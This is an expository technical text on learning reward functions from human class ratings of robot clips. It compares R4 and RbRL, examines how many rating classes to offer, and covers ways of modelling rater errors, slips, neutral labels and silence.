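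This can reverse the order. Suppose 960 clips belong to class 0, 16 to class 1, 12 to class 2 and 12 to class 3. The rater labels 48 of the class-0 clips (5%) as class 3 and labels every other clip correctly. The average rating is then 0.15 for class-0 clips and 1 for class-1 clips, so the analysis predicts the right order. But 48 of the 60 clips labelled class 3 belong to class 0, so 80% of R4's draws contain one of these mislabelled clips.

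Suppose the reward model gives all clips of the same true class the same return. If it orders the classes correctly, R4's loss is 2.125 in a draw with a labeling mistake and 0 in a draw without one, for an average of 1.70. If it wrongly puts the class-0 clips above those in class 1, the loss is 1.625 with a mistake and 0.5 without, for an average of 1.40. In this set-up, the wrong order has the lower average loss once more than half of the top labels are mistakes, which is most likely early in training, when few clips belong in the top class.

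In simulation, R4 handled noise well. On the pendulum task, RbRL failed when 10% of the labels were moved up or down by one class, and R4 with 80% moved did about as well as RbRL with 10%. But the test favoured R4, because moving labels up and down equally often leaves the average of a middle class unchanged, and the dataset contained the same number of clips from each class.

### Results with simulated and human raters

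For the main simulated comparison, Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings while the agent trained, and ran each method five times. The preference methods received as many comparisons as the rating methods received ratings, although each comparison involves two clips. The table gives each method's average final return, measured with the true reward.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | Best of three preference methods |
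|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Two-legged robot, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 scores much higher than RbRL on four tasks and about the same on the two four-legged ones. The size of the gap depends partly on the set-up, since RbRL has scored far higher on the walking task with longer training.

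The statistical tests support less than the paper claims. Kharyal and colleagues state that R4 learned significantly faster than every other method on three tasks, using a threshold of 0.0125 to allow for multiple comparisons. In their tables, R4 meets that threshold against all four other methods only on the humanoid task. They also report a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between final returns of 737 and 627. Five runs per method with the reported spreads of 173 and 199 would give a p-value of about 0.4, so the test probably treated several measurements from the same run as independent.

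R4 also did better than RbRL when both learned from fixed sets of simulated ratings, which removes differences in how the methods choose clips. On Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target, R4's final return was −19.9 and RbRL's was −39.1. On the cheetah, the returns were 3,638 and 1,746. On the pendulum, they were similar, but R4 learned faster.

The human study also used fixed sets of clips. Of the eight participants, seven rated clips for Reacher and six for Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward. Participants read guidance on what counted as good behaviour and could skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers randomly picked 100 ratings per person and task, then trained five reward models on each sample and a new agent for each model.

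| Task | R4 | RbRL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.006 |

This is the best evidence for R4, because the labels came from people who varied widely in how they used the scale. But the study was small, and R4's Reacher agents were still poor. The rated clips had an average return of −13.3, so agents trained with R4 did worse than the average clip in the data, and those trained with RbRL were close to the worst clip, at −45. Participants were told to prefer slow, controlled movement, which the true reward may value differently, but 100 ratings were probably too few for either method to learn the task well.

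In Hopper, clips could last up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, so the better clips were usually longer. Even a reward model that gives the same small positive reward at every step would rank many clips correctly.

### What the order leaves out

Many reward functions can put the same clips in the same order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two reward functions predict exactly the same data, no amount of it can distinguish them. This matters only if they lead to different policies.

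Returns that satisfy the same loss may not favor the same behavior. Suppose the walking robot can shuffle, which always produces a neutral clip, or try to stride, which produces a good clip half the time and a fall, rated bad, the other half. Returns of 0, 1 and 10 for bad, neutral and good satisfy R4's loss, and so do returns of 0, 1 and 1.5 once ε is small enough. Striding has an average return of 5 under the first set, which is better than shuffling's return of 1, but only 0.75 under the second.

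In practice, R4's training settings influence the spacing between classes. The loss stops pushing classes apart once their clips are ε apart, and the penalty on large rewards discourages wider gaps. Together they favour roughly equal steps between classes, much as regression does, though R4 allows more variation within a class.

A class-probability model can get some information about spacing from the rater's inconsistency. If she calls one clip good 60% of the time and another 95%, the second is further above the boundary, by an amount that depends on the assumed error curve. R4 doesn't model these frequencies, so it can't estimate the chance that a clip will be rated "bad". Without that estimate, it can't flag improbable labels or pick clips whose ratings are hard to predict.

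R4 also has no counterpart to k or s. Its remaining loss can't replace them because it combines label variance with reward-model errors, and it changes with the number of classes and the clips in each draw. A researcher who needs probabilities or a noise estimate could fit a cumulative model to R4's returns after training, with the same precautions as for any boundaries added later.

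## How many rating classes to offer

The methods so far take the number of classes, n, as given, but someone has to choose it before rating starts. With two classes, a rater can only call the robot's walk bad or good. With seven, she can give a stagger and a shuffle different ratings, but she is also more likely to label the same clip differently the next time she sees it.

### The information in one rating

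Information theory puts both effects on one scale, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the classes occur with probabilities p(0) to p(n−1), their entropy is

H = −p(0) log₂ p(0) − … − p(n−1) log₂ p(n−1)

When n classes are equally common, a rater who never makes a mistake provides an average of log₂ n bits per label, which is 1 bit for two classes, 1.58 for three and 2.32 for five.

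With a real rater, part of the variation in the labels is noise. Suppose we already know which class each clip deserves. Any uncertainty that remains about the label must come from the rater, so we subtract its entropy:

information per rating = entropy of the labels − entropy that remains once the deserved class is known

The table works this out for equally common classes. The accuracies are made up.

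| Classes | Correct labels | Where the errors fall | Entropy of the labels | Entropy from noise | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | the other class | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 85% | evenly on both wrong classes | 1.585 | 0.760 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 60% | evenly on all four wrong classes | 2.322 | 1.771 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 60% | only on the two nearest classes | 2.322 | 1.371 | 0.951 |

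Going from two classes to three pays off here, even though the rater makes three times as many mistakes. Five classes at 60% accuracy carry less information than two if the mistakes scatter evenly. But someone who hesitates over a "good" clip is far more likely to call it "ok" than "very bad". If all the errors fall on the nearest classes, the same 60% accuracy gives the highest figure in the table. (The last row treats "very bad" and "very good" as neighbours, so that every class has two. If the end classes have only one neighbour, which takes all their errors, the figure is 1.09.)

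The accuracy a five-class rater needs therefore depends on how her errors are distributed. To match the three-class rater in the table, she must be right about 70% of the time if her errors are spread across the other classes, but only about 50% of the time if they fall in adjacent classes.

The 95% in the first row may be too high. In the button-pressing study by Yu and colleagues, people choosing between good and bad repeated their label 76.3% of the time. If each label independently matches the person's usual verdict with the same probability, that probability is about 86%, since 0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76. Such a label carries 0.42 bits. The 0–10 ratings were much less repeatable, but they were still found to help the robot learn when the algorithm handled them properly.

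Ratings also carry less information when the classes are not equally common. If 95% of clips are bad, 4% neutral and 1% good, as can happen early in training, even an error-free rating carries only 0.32 bits on average.

### What blurred impressions allow

For one kind of error, we can use the cumulative model to calculate how fast accuracy falls as classes are added. Suppose the clips' returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the classes are equally wide, and the rater's impressions have a logistic error of scale s = 0.1, as in the earlier examples. The next table shows how often her label matches the band that contains the return, and how much information it gives about the return.

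| Classes | Labels in the right band | Information about the return (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 55% | 0.83 |
| no limit | – | 0.91 |

With five classes, the rater chooses the wrong class almost half the time, but her labels still carry about 50% more information than with two. More classes would help little, since even an infinitely fine scale would add only 0.08 bits.

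Noise in the rater's judgments can't by itself make a finer scale worse, at least if its classes subdivide the coarser ones, because a researcher could merge the finer labels to recover the coarse ones. Extra classes can still do harm for other reasons. The rater may lose track of what a 6 means or take longer over each clip, or the learning algorithm may handle the labels badly.

### A fixed k with more classes

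RbRL has a problem of the last kind. In the softmax model, the log-odds between two neighbouring classes are k times their combined width times the distance of R from their shared boundary. If all classes have width 1/n, the combined width is 2/n, and a clip at the midpoint of its class is 1/(2n) from the boundary. The log-odds of the right class over its neighbour are therefore

k/n²

With k fixed, doubling the number of classes cuts these log-odds to a quarter. The table gives the results for k = 30.

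| Classes | Log-odds over a neighbour | Odds | Probability of a central class at its midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 1,800 to 1 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 28 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.5 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.39 |

With two classes, the probability is that of either class at its own midpoint. The same k describes a rater who is almost perfect with two classes but mislabels a typical clip more than half the time with eight. To keep the odds at 28 to 1, k would have to rise from 30 with three classes to 120 with six.

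Whether this is a fault depends on the rater. A person with blurred impressions does mislabel more clips as the classes get narrower. For the rater with s = 0.1, the best-matching k is 10 with two classes, about 13 with three and about 15 with very many, so a fixed k fits her quite well. But a simulated rater that sorts clips by their true return makes no mistakes at any n, so the same k fits worse with every added class. Most experiments on the number of classes use simulated raters of this kind.

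Unequal bands can make the problem worse. If a class has width w and its neighbour has width v, the log-odds of the class over its neighbour at the class's midpoint are k w (w + v)/2. If two neighbouring classes each cover 5% of the range and k = 30, the log-odds are 0.075, or odds of 1.08 to 1, so the model gives both classes almost the same probability at that midpoint.

We can't tell whether this affected an experiment without knowing its k. Wu and colleagues, in their study of regression combined with classification, used k = 30 for every number of classes from two to six, so their comparison of class counts was also a comparison of assumed noise levels. White and colleagues give k = 30 for their five-class illustration of the curves but no value for their experiments. Kharyal and colleagues don't state k for the version of RbRL they compared with R4 either.

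One earlier result suggests that the effect on training may be small. k = 1 performed best in four of Rose and colleagues' six combinations of robot and class count, though the differences were noisy. For at least one robot, then, the same k was best with both two and six classes. If training worked best at a fixed level of k/n², the best k for six classes would be nine times the best k for two.

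### Simulated ratings: the walker and the four-legged robot

White and colleagues varied the number of rating classes, n, using simulated ratings on two robots, with ten runs per setting. They divided the largest possible range of segment reward evenly into n classes, and the simulated rater never made a mistake. On the two-legged walker, more classes gave better results, and RbRL with five or six classes beat the preference method. But on the four-legged robot, Quadruped, RbRL beat the preference method with two or three classes and got worse as classes were added.

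The same group's later results show the same split. In the study that steered the policy away from low-rated clips, Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary RbRL on six tasks with three to six classes. The table gives average returns and standard errors over ten runs.

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 342 ± 48 | 403 ± 61 | 350 ± 40 | 307 ± 40 |
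| Ball in cup | 706 ± 104 | 789 ± 85 | 698 ± 105 | 829 ± 58 |
| Finger spinning | 531 ± 31 | 512 ± 24 | 558 ± 45 | 560 ± 20 |
| Cheetah | 163 ± 42 | 239 ± 35 | 205 ± 16 | 235 ± 46 |
| Walker | 633 ± 49 | 606 ± 44 | 723 ± 41 | 798 ± 29 |
| Quadruped | 454 ± 89 | 308 ± 62 | 228 ± 40 | 200 ± 46 |

The walker gains 165 and Quadruped loses 255 when the number of classes rises from three to six, and both changes are more than twice the standard error of the difference. The other four tasks show no clear trend. It is unclear from the study whether people or a program gave the ratings, but a program is much more likely because ordinary RbRL alone took 240 runs. The study is not a fully independent check because it comes from the same group and uses the same tasks and rating model.

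White and colleagues suspect that the decline on Quadruped in their experiment comes from the thresholds between the simulated classes. Human error can't be the cause, since no human rated anything. If most of the robot's clips fall in one part of the range, evenly spaced thresholds can leave some classes nearly empty, and RbRL then gives those classes very narrow bands. The result would then depend on where each task's clips fall, which is consistent with the results differing between the two robots.

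The k/n² effect is a weaker explanation. It depends only on k and n, so if both robots had the same k, it flattened the curves equally for both. It could still matter if flatter curves, which spread the returns further apart, help one task and hurt another. Repeating the experiment with k proportional to n² would test this. If Quadruped's decline disappeared, the cause would be the rating model rather than the number of classes.

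In another simulated test, on the robot-arm task Reacher, Kharyal and colleagues trained R4 and RbRL on ratings with different numbers of classes. R4's learning curves changed little with the number of classes, while RbRL's depended strongly on it. R4 has neither k nor boundaries, so this result would be expected if RbRL's trouble comes from its rating model. But the two methods differ in too many other ways for this test to show that k is the cause.

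In Wu and colleagues' regression study, the best number of classes varied by task, but changing the number of classes in their method also changes the regression targets. For a 50-step clip, the target for the top class is 3.26 with two classes and 4.84 with six, so the results don't show the effect of a finer scale alone.

### People with two to eleven classes

There is much less evidence from human raters. In White and colleagues' only test of n with a person, one of the authors rated clips of the running cheetah using each number of classes from two to eight, with three runs for each. The agents learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that performance dropped at eight because it is hard to give each of that many classes a clear meaning.

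That is plausible, but 21 runs with one expert can't establish it. If n had no effect, two and eight classes would still be the two worst of the seven settings about 5% of the time. The rater also knew the purpose of the test and may have improved with practice. And if k stayed fixed, the softmax model assumed much more noise with eight classes than with two, which could cause a drop even with a perfectly consistent rater.

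In a 2000 survey study, *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, Preston and Colman asked 149 people to rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with two to eleven points and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and the ability to tell respondents apart, and results improved up to about seven points. With more than ten points, people's answers tended to be less stable when they took the survey again. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best, followed closely by the seven- and nine-point scales.

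Seven points is more than the walking robot's three classes would suggest, but the two settings differ. A customer rates a visit she remembers and can take as long as she likes. A rater of robot clips judges hundreds in a row, each one or two seconds long, and early on most of them show the robot falling over. Survey researchers also want to measure differences between people, which are unwanted in data used to learn one person's reward.

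People who rate robots seem to want more than three classes when they can choose. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study used between four and twelve.

A finer scale also leaves more room for people to disagree about what its points mean. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes numerical scores as much more expressive than comparisons, but warns that annotators calibrate them poorly and agree with one another less, and that the order of examples biases the scores. It presents a short set of named classes, for example from very bad to very good, as a way to simplify data collection.

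Wu and colleagues suggest spacing class boundaries by the just noticeable difference, a term from psychology for the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. The number of classes would then depend on the task instead of a general rule. However, this method may give too few classes. The blurred rater above gets many five-class labels wrong because neighbouring classes look alike to her, but those labels still carry more information than three-class ones.

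### Speed and effort

A rating that carries more information may also take longer, so the useful measure is bits of information per minute. The best timing data come from the user study by White and colleagues, which used only two classes. They recruited 20 people who didn't know the simulated robots. Seven taught a cheetah to run, seven taught a swimming robot to move forward, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between.

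On average, people gave a rating every 4.3 seconds and a preference every 6.9 seconds. For the cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, which White and colleagues attributed to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

Part of the difference is that a comparison involves two clips. People got through about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. But an algorithm learns from answers, and a two-class rating and a preference can each carry at most one bit. At these speeds, ratings that are right about 93% of the time give as many bits a minute as preferences that are never wrong. These bits aren't interchangeable, though, since only a rating shows whether a clip is good.

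Other tasks may give different results. In *When Is It Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk complete several kinds of task, using both numerical scores and comparisons. Comparisons were typically faster and had less noise per answer, though each answer usually carried less information. Both their theory and their experiments show that comparing gives a smaller final error when the comparisons have low enough noise. These results are compatible with those of White and colleagues, because giving a numerical score takes more thought than choosing between "good" and "bad", but they suggest that ratings could lose their speed advantage as the scale gets finer.

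The agents in White and colleagues' study learned about as well from ratings as from preferences on the cheetah, and as well or better on the swimmer. One cheetah participant's ratings produced a final reward below −10, while most other sessions ended above 20. White and colleagues also average the top three participants for each method, and by that measure ratings did clearly better on both robots. Picking the best three after the fact favours whichever method has more variable results, so the averages over all seven participants are the safer guide. An author who gave both kinds of label also got better results with ratings, but from only one run per robot.

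The backflip has no predefined score, so White and colleagues watched videos of the best agents from each method. They report that both had learned to flip, and that the rating-trained agent came closer to what they had in mind. As far as their description shows, they knew which method had produced each video, so this is weak evidence.

The questionnaire results favour ratings more clearly. Participants found giving preferences more demanding and felt more insecure and discouraged while doing it. They also thought they had done the task more successfully with ratings. Yet they were evenly split on which method they liked better, and one person preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

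The only workload figures for larger numbers of classes come from Kharyal and colleagues. Their participants used at least four classes and rated the overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). This suggests that the effort was modest, but it doesn't show how much effort the extra classes added, because nobody in the study gave preferences or used a fixed two-class scale.

Work on other kinds of question shows why the choice of how many classes to offer has to take answering speed into account. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people judging whether words are positive or negative. It timed online workers on three kinds of question, then used simulated annotators based on human data to count how many answers a classifier needs to reach 75% accuracy. The last column below multiplies the time per answer by the number of answers needed.

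| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking takes slightly less time overall. Most experiments in reward learning measure only the number of answers, which would favor ranking here.

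Finer-grained answers can improve learning even when people don't notice the benefit. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared simple choices between two robot trajectories with a slider that showed how strongly the person preferred one. Users found the simple choices slightly easier and did not think the slider let them express more. The robot still learned considerably better from the slider, both in simulation and in the user study.

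The same arithmetic applies to the number of rating classes. For the blurred rater, a five-class rating carries 55% more information than a two-class rating. If a two-class rating takes 4.3 seconds, five classes yield more information per minute as long as each rating takes less than about 6.6 seconds. Going from three classes to five adds only 16%, so slightly slower ratings can cancel the gain.

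A short pilot can replace these assumptions with measurements. A researcher could have a few people rate the same clips with three, five and seven classes, repeat some of the clips, and record how long each rating takes. How often a rater changes her answer on repeated clips, and by how many classes, gives a rough estimate of the noise, though it doesn't include mistakes she makes the same way every time.

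Without a pilot, five named classes are a sensible start. They capture most of the information available from the blurred rater, and people can still say what each class means. A scale that is too fine is also easier to fix than one that is too coarse, because merging two classes takes no new labels, while splitting one means rating its clips again. Anyone who merges classes in RbRL should also revisit k. At k = 30, going from five equal classes to three raises the odds of the right class over its neighbour from 3.3:1 to 28:1. Keeping the odds at 3.3:1 would require lowering k to about 11.

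## Wrong, careless and missing labels

A rater may choose the wrong label by accident, pick "neutral" to avoid deciding, or give no label at all, for reasons that have little to do with how good the clip is. The noise parameter k can't represent these errors because it models only uncertainty near a boundary between rating categories.

### Slips

Suppose a rater answers at random 6% of the time. With three classes, a third of those answers are right by luck, so 4% of her labels are wrong, and she calls even the best clip "bad" 2% of the time. The softmax model with three equal classes could match that 2% if k fell to about 5.4, but it would then give a clip in the centre of the neutral band only a 48% chance of being labelled "neutral". If k = 30 describes this rater when she is paying attention, she calls that clip "neutral" about 90% of the time.

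Slips therefore need a parameter of their own. If e is the chance of a random answer, the probability of label i becomes

(1 − e) Q(i) + e/n

Christiano and colleagues made the same allowance for comparisons, but here it is spread over n classes. With e = 0.06 and n = 3, a label to which the rating model gives a probability of 0.001 has a corrected probability of 0.021, so it adds 3.9 to the loss instead of 6.9. No label can add more than about 3.9, because the corrected probability never falls below e/n, which is 0.02 here. Labels with a high probability add slightly more to the loss than before. For example, a label with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.14 instead of 0.11.

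The correction also weakens the push that a label gives to the clip's return. It multiplies the push by

(1 − e) Q(c) / ((1 − e) Q(c) + e/n)

where c is the recorded class. This fraction is the probability that the label is genuine, given the current reward model. It is 96% for a label with Q = 0.5 and 4.5% for one with Q = 0.001, so a label that looks like a slip barely moves the return.

This only works if the reward model is roughly right. An untrained network may put an excellent clip at the bottom of the range, and with k = 30 the rater's correct "good" would look like a slip and have almost no effect. A lower k early in training would help. At k = 1, the model gives the worst clip a 22% chance of "good", and the same label keeps 91% of its effect.

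Ignoring slips distorts the returns as well as the loss. If the rater above sees an excellent clip many times, she labels it good 96% of the time, neutral 2% and bad 2%. With k = 30 and the boundaries fixed, the return that best fits these labels is about 0.80 without the correction, which is below the middle of the good band, and at the top of the range with it.

An experiment with comparisons shows how much the kind of error can matter. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) trained a simulated lunar lander directly on judgments of which attempt went better, without a reward model. With no errors, the average return was 262. With about 25% of the judgments wrong, it was 258 when the errors were concentrated on near-ties and 70 when they were random. Random errors at this rate halve the average signal from every comparison, while errors near ties leave the clear comparisons almost intact.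 A second version, which also learned to predict how good each state was, scored 259 even with the random errors.

### The error matrix

Slips spread evenly over the classes, but many errors have a direction. A cautious rater may often choose "neutral" for a clip that she thinks is bad or good. An error matrix lists the chance of each recorded class for each class she means:

| Class she means | Records bad | Records neutral | Records good |
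|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Good | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose the rating model gives a clip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the class the rater means. To predict what she records, multiply each probability by its row and add up the columns. The chance of a recorded "neutral" is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34

and the chances of "bad" and "good" are 0.09 and 0.57. The cross-entropy loss then compares these three numbers with the recorded label. The slip correction is a special case, whose matrix for e = 0.06 has 0.96 on the diagonal and 0.02 everywhere else.

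Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this procedure forward correction. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the noisy labels with the corrected loss gives the same solution as training on clean labels with the ordinary loss. The proof requires the matrix to be correct and invertible. If a rater's labels don't help tell two classes apart, the matrix has two identical rows and is not invertible.

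With the correction, a recorded "neutral" may stand for any of the three labels. Of the 0.34 in the example, 0.14 comes from clips the rater thinks are good, so a recorded "neutral" has a 41% chance of meaning "good", a 53% chance of meaning "neutral" and a 6% chance of meaning "bad". The push on the return is the average of the pushes from those three labels, weighted by these chances. For a clip in the middle of the good band, with k = 30 and equal classes, a "neutral" label pushes the return down with a strength of 19 without the correction and 2 with it.

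The same paper also tests backward correction, which leaves the predictions unchanged and multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For the cautious rater, the corrected loss for a recorded "good" is 1.27 times the loss for "good", minus 0.29 times the loss for "neutral", plus 0.02 times the loss for "bad". On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, but it can be negative for a single label. If the model gives a clip probabilities of 0.001 for "bad", 0.039 for "neutral" and 0.96 for "good", the corrected loss for a "good" label is −0.75. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction usually worked better, and suspect that the matrix inversion or the altered shape of the loss makes backward correction harder to train.

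### How much the correction helps

The main experiments used images with deliberately added label errors. In each affected class, a fixed share of the labels was changed to one similar class, such as cat to dog. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Images | Labels changed in affected classes | No correction | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 20% | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
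| Handwritten digits | 60% | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Objects, 10 classes | 20% | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| Objects, 10 classes | 60% | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| Objects, 100 classes | 20% | 63.5 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| Objects, 100 classes | 60% | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

(The object results come from single runs of a 32-layer network for 10 classes and a 44-layer one for 100.)

The large gains appear only with 60% errors, where the wrong label is more common than the right one in the affected classes. Nothing in the labels shows which of the two is correct, so the true matrix supplies information that the uncorrected method lacks. With 20% errors, the network mostly finds the right class without the matrix.

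These image accuracies probably understate the value of the correction for reward learning, because they depend only on which class is most likely, while a return depends on the probabilities themselves. A slip rate of 6% could move an excellent clip from the top of the range to 0.80 without changing its most likely class.

Forward correction helped only slightly with naturally occurring label errors. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on a million clothing photos with unreliable labels, and estimated the matrix from photos that also had a carefully checked label. The correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on 50,000 checked photos alone gave 75.2%, and training the corrected network further on the checked photos gave 80.4%. They didn't run that last step from the uncorrected network, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed. For a rating study, this suggests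 that time spent collecting careful labels may improve accuracy more than an elaborate model of label errors.

### Where the matrix comes from

The simplest way to estimate a matrix is to mix clips whose class is beyond dispute into the session and count the labels the rater gives them. If the rater mislabels 4% of these clips on a three-class scale and the errors split evenly between the two wrong classes, e is 0.04 × 3/2 = 0.06.

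A full matrix needs far more checking. With 100 clips per class, an entry of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. That means checking 300 clips for three classes and 500 for five, whereas White and colleagues' participants gave only about 420 ratings in half an hour. Estimating fewer parameters is more realistic. Two rates, one for answering at random and one for choosing "neutral" out of habit, would describe most of the cautious rater's behavior.

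Patrini and colleagues also estimate the matrix without any checked labels. They assume that each class has at least one "perfect example", an item that certainly belongs to it. If a photo is certainly a cat, the chance that its recorded label is "dog" is the cat-to-dog entry of the matrix. So they train a network on the noisy labels, find the photo with the highest predicted probability of "cat", and use the network's predictions for that photo as the cat row. This can be unreliable. With 100 classes and 60% errors (the last column of the table), correcting with the estimated matrix was slightly worse than not correcting.

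This method suits ratings at the ends of the scale, where perfect examples exist, such as a robot lying on its back, which is certainly bad. In the middle, they may not exist. With k = 30, even a clip in the exact centre of the neutral band has a 7% chance of seeming bad or good to the rater. The method counts this uncertainty as error, so for the cautious rater it would estimate the neutral row as 0.07, 0.85 and 0.07 instead of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Lower values of k make the estimate less accurate.

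Gradient descent could instead learn the matrix along with the model's other parameters. According to Patrini and colleagues, an earlier network that did this needed a special penalty and a fixed update schedule to work, so they estimate the matrix first and train afterwards. When several people rate the same clips, their disagreements can also be used to estimate the matrix.

### Errors that look like the reward

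We can't always tell a rater's errors from her judgment by her labels. A rater who records many neutrals may have the habit described by the matrix, or she may have a wide neutral band. The two explanations differ most for extreme clips. A rater with a wide band still calls the worst falls bad nearly every time, whereas the cautious rater calls a fifth of them neutral. If the data contain few extreme clips, both explanations may fit equally well, but they lead to different returns.

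RbRL sets its boundaries from the label counts, so rating errors shift the boundaries too. Suppose 40 clips are clearly bad, 20 clearly neutral and 40 clearly good. On average, the cautious rater records 33, 34 and 33, so the count-matching rule puts 34 clips in the neutral band instead of 20. Applying the error matrix as well would count her caution twice, and the model would predict about 44 neutral labels. The algorithm needs to set the boundaries from corrected counts instead. Multiplying 33, 34 and 33 by the inverse of the matrix gives back 40, 20 and 40.

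A rater who wants good walking but reads the scale upside down gives the same labels as a rater who reads it correctly and wants falls. Reversing the reward and mirroring the boundaries produces identical probabilities, so the data cannot show which rater gave the labels. A researcher has to assume that raters mostly record what they mean.

An error matrix also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on a clip's class, not on the clip itself. Suppose a rater never notices when the robot drags one foot and always calls those clips good. No matrix describes this, since she labels other bad clips correctly. The reward model will learn that dragging a foot is fine, just as it would if she didn't mind it. Patrini and colleagues note that little is known about learning under errors of this kind. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, mentions later work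 that estimates matrices for errors that depend on the item.

### Correcting the labels themselves

The survey also describes methods that give suspect examples less weight, or that replace each label with a blend of the label and the model's own prediction. *Ordinal Adaptive Correction* (Sedighi Moghaddam and Mohammadi, 2025) applies blending to ordered classes. It treats each label as a normal distribution whose mean starts at the recorded class and whose standard deviation represents the label's uncertainty. Several networks each train on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest. Each label's mean then moves a little towards the prediction, and its standard deviation grows if the prediction is further from the mean than expected.

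If a clip is labeled "neutral", which is coded as 1, and the networks predict 1.8, a step size of 0.1 changes the label to 1.08. After many rounds, a label can end up in another class if the predictions continue to differ from it. The step is smaller for rare classes, where the predictions are based on less data.

In a test on estimating people's age group from photos, with 40% of the labels altered, one variant of the method reduced the average error from 0.86 to 0.62 classes. But the method assumes that the errors are unbiased. Before each update, it shifts the predictions so that their average within each class equals the class number, so a consistently generous rater's labels would stay too high on average. Moving labels towards predictions is also risky in reward learning, where the rater may be the only source of information about a new behaviour. When the robot takes its first good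 stride, all the networks may predict "neutral" because none of them was trained on one.

### Neutral labels and skipped clips

"Neutral" is an unusually ambiguous label. It can mean that the walk is mediocre, that the rater can't decide, or that she has stopped paying attention and is pressing the middle button because it's easiest. Only the first meaning implies that the return belongs in the middle of the range.

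If a rater's doubt or inattention doesn't depend on the clip, one extra parameter can represent it. If she presses "neutral" for these reasons 10% of the time, a clip that would otherwise get "neutral" with probability 0.001 gets it with probability of about 0.10, so that label adds 2.3 to the loss instead of 6.9. But real doubt is more common near the boundaries between categories, so a "neutral" pressed out of doubt still carries some information about the clip's quality. A separate "can't tell" button, like the skip option in Kharyal and colleagues' study, is simpler.

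Dropping the skipped clips is harmless if the chance of a skip depends only on the clip, because the remaining labels for each clip still appear in the right proportions. It causes a bias if the chance also depends on the label the rater was about to give. Suppose she wavers evenly between "neutral" and "good" on a clip, but skips it half the times she leans towards "neutral". Two thirds of the labels she gives will then be "good", and the clip will look better than she thinks it is.

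### When the trainer says nothing

In live training, the agent keeps moving whether or not the person responds, so missing labels are common. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) treats silence as a third kind of answer, alongside reward and punishment. In its model, the trainer first judges whether a move was correct, and makes a mistake with probability ε. She then stays silent with probability μ+ if she thinks the move was correct, or μ− if she thinks it was wrong. Otherwise she gives the reward or punishment that matches her judgment.

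Many trainers mostly hand out rewards, as dog owners do with treats. With μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Move | Reward | Silence | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

This is an error matrix with two rows and three columns. For a trainer who mostly rewards, silence is 4.6 times as likely after a wrong move as after a correct one, so if both were equally likely beforehand, one silence lowers the chance that the move was correct to 18%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the two silence rates swap, and silence raises the chance to 82%. If the two rates are equal, silence leaves the chance at 50%. An algorithm that mistakes a trainer who mostly rewards for one who mostly punishes, or the reverse, therefore adjusts its estimate in the wrong direction after every silence.

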